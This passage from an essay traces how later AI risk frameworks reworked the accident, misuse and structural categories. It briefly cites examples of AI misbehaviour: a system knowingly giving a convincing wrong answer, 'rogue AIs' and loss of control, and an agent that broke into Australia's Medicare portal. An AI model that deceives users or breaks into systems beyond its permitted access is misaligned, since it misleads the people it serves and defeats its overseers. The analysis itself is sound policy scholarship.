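By 2023 some teachers were using the ideas without the labels. The overview of BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)*, a course that Garfinkel advised on, describes powerful AIs in conflict with human interests, AI-assisted bioterrorism, and conflict that AI makes worse. These correspond roughly to accident, misuse and structural risk.

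### How later frameworks divided the same ground

*The AI Risk Spectrum* is one of many recent attempts to classify the dangers of AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists seven such schemes. Five have a heading for misuse or malicious people, and three use the word "systemic". Only *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, uses "structural".

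The table compares four frameworks with the original split.

| Framework | Accident risk | Misuse risk | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Split into "organizational risks" and "rogue AIs" | Kept as "malicious use" | Narrowed to "AI race" |
| Shah and colleagues, April 2025 | Split into "misalignment" and "mistakes" | Kept, but only where the user acts against the developer's intent | Kept and defined, then left out of scope |
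| *The AI Risk Spectrum*, September 2025 | "Misalignment" is a category, and accidents are a "risk amplifier" | Kept | Split into "systemic risks" and amplifiers such as competition |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Renamed "malfunctions" | Kept as "malicious use" | Replaced by "systemic risks", which cover jobs and human autonomy |

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues chose four headings that resemble the columns of Yampolskiy's 2015 table. Malicious use is harm on purpose, organizational risks are mostly mistakes, and rogue AIs become dangerous independently. The AI race replaces Yampolskiy's "environment", under which he had listed cosmic rays and signals from space. Organizational risks also include the kind of accidents that Perrow studied.

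But a race is only one kind of structural pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had also asked whether a technology makes attack and defense look alike, or leaves people less certain about one another's plans. An AI safety textbook with its own online course now opens with Hendrycks's four headings, so newcomers can learn this scheme much as earlier students learned the three-way split.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* treats competition differently, classing race dynamics and failures to cooperate as "risk amplifiers" that can make misuse, misalignment and systemic risks more likely or more severe. Its systemic risks are effects on society, such as mass unemployment, the concentration of power and people's growing dependence on machines. The idea of an amplifier is close to Clarke and Whittlestone's view that structure is a way of looking at any risk. It also means that nobody has to decide whether a rushed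 release that goes wrong is structural or an accident, since the rush can amplify a risk from another category.

The split also changed when it reached people outside AI research. An article in HSToday, a homeland security news outlet, combines misuse and accidents into one category, keeps structural risks, and adds misaligned objectives. Like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, it argues that people should look beyond accidents and misuse, but it focuses on the decisions AI systems make for themselves.

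### Google DeepMind's definition

In the DeepMind paper, Shah, Dafoe and 28 colleagues define structural risks as harms that arise from interactions between several people, institutions or machines and that "would not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour", or by changing one system's alignment or safety controls. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had offered this single-agent test as an assumption that is true of many situations. Shah and colleagues made it the criterion for whether a harm counts as structural.

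They also changed what the test measures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were concerned with the level of risk beforehand, while the DeepMind wording is about a harm that has already happened. In the earlier example of ten companies, each with a 20% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk hardly changes if one company withdraws. But if there is a disaster, the chance that only one company caused one is:

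(10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 0.30

In those cases, changing that company's behavior would have prevented the harm. If we treat each company as one person and take the definition literally, the same situation leads to structural harm about 70% of the time and another kind about 30% of the time, depending on luck.

A diagram in the paper describes structural risks differently, as cases where "no single agent is at fault". The ten factory owners who knowingly polluted one another were each partly at fault, but none could have prevented much of the pollution alone. The harm is therefore structural under the written definition, but perhaps not under the diagram's.

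The paper has no category called "accident". Two of its authors, Rohin Shah and Sebastian Farquhar, had taken part in the 2023 argument about that word. They and their colleagues instead distinguish between harm that an AI system causes knowingly and harm it doesn't foresee:

- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. For example, it gives a convincing answer that it knows to be wrong.
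- **Mistakes:** the system doesn't know that its actions will cause harm. For example, an agent that runs a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.

This answers Ngo's objection that deliberate misbehavior is unlike an ordinary accident. But Shah and colleagues use "know" so broadly that it covers an "instinctive" bias that a model picked up in training, and cases where training has convinced the model that its developer is wrong. Investigators may therefore find the distinction hard to apply. For example, the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was misaligned if it knew in this sense that OpenAI wouldn't want it to, and otherwise it made a mistake.

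The definition of misuse leaves a gap. Users misuse an AI system only if they act against the developer's intent, so a government that builds its own system to track dissidents isn't misusing it. The system may be doing exactly what its developer wants, so the harm needn't involve a mistake, and it is hardly structural if one ruler could stop it. Brundage and colleagues could easily have called this malicious use. Shah and colleagues, who grouped risks that call for similar remedies, allow for such gaps. They write that their scheme is "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and don't cover everything.

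The paper defines structural risks but leaves them out of its scope because the category is much bigger, each risk often needs its own approach, and a developer can do less about problems that require new norms or institutions. It adds that technical work can still help indirectly. If developers know how to train a model to follow any given standard, governments can set standards for them to meet. The paper also leaves out mistakes, because ordinary safety engineering already works well against them.

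These are fair reasons for a technical paper, but if a harm is structural only when no single agent could have prevented it, a single developer will find it hard to prevent almost by definition. A developer can still have influence. In the model of a race between two teams, one careful team could remove most of the risk if its rival could trust it.

Dafoe also co-authored the 2018 report on malicious use, which left structural risks for others to address. He and his colleagues did the same in 2025, although these risks had by then been named and defined.

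### What the *International AI Safety Report* means by "systemic"

Bengio and colleagues wrote mainly for policymakers, with advice from experts whom more than 30 countries and international organizations had nominated. They sorted the risks of general-purpose AI under three headings:

- **Malicious use:** crime and fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of control.
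- **Systemic risks:** effects on the labor market and on human autonomy.

Of the report's three headings, only malicious use and malfunctions closely match the older categories. The third, "systemic", describes the kind of damage, whereas "structural" describes its cause. It is closer to Karnofsky's "other risks" of 2016, which covered the wider effects of AI on society, than to anything Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed. They mentioned job losses, but their best-developed example was nuclear deterrence. No heading in the report's chapter on risks is about arms races or companies that rush.

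Malicious use takes up about half of that chapter, with 26 of the 51 pages on specific risks, while malfunctions get 13 and systemic risks get 12. Page counts are only a rough guide to importance, but a reader of the chapter would learn much more about criminals than about incentives. The selection is partly deliberate, because Bengio and colleagues concentrated on risks from the most advanced AI and left out some subjects that the 2025 edition had covered, including bias, privacy and the environment.

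The headings also overlap. Someone who lets a chatbot make most of their decisions has lost some autonomy, which is a systemic risk. That person is also an easier target for anyone who tampers with the chatbot's answers, which is malicious use.

Other writers define "systemic" differently. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which follows the EU's definition, sorts the risks in 86 papers into 13 categories. One of these is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues count as a malfunction. Two officials who both give priority to systemic risks could therefore fund quite different work.

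### Sorting by what a model can do

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made decisions about their models under policies that relied on thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, rather than on the three-way split. Google DeepMind does something similar in practice. As its main defense against misuse, it first tests whether a model is capable of serious harm, then adds safeguards if it is.

It makes sense for developers to sort risks this way, because they can test a model's abilities before release but not the intentions of everyone who will use it. One ability can also matter for several kinds of risk. A model that is good at hacking might help a criminal, break into a government website on its own, or give a rival country a reason to rush out its own model.

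A test of the model alone can't measure how likely that rush is, because the likelihood depends on what the rival knows and fears. The companies' policies address competition mostly in the clauses that depend on what rivals do.
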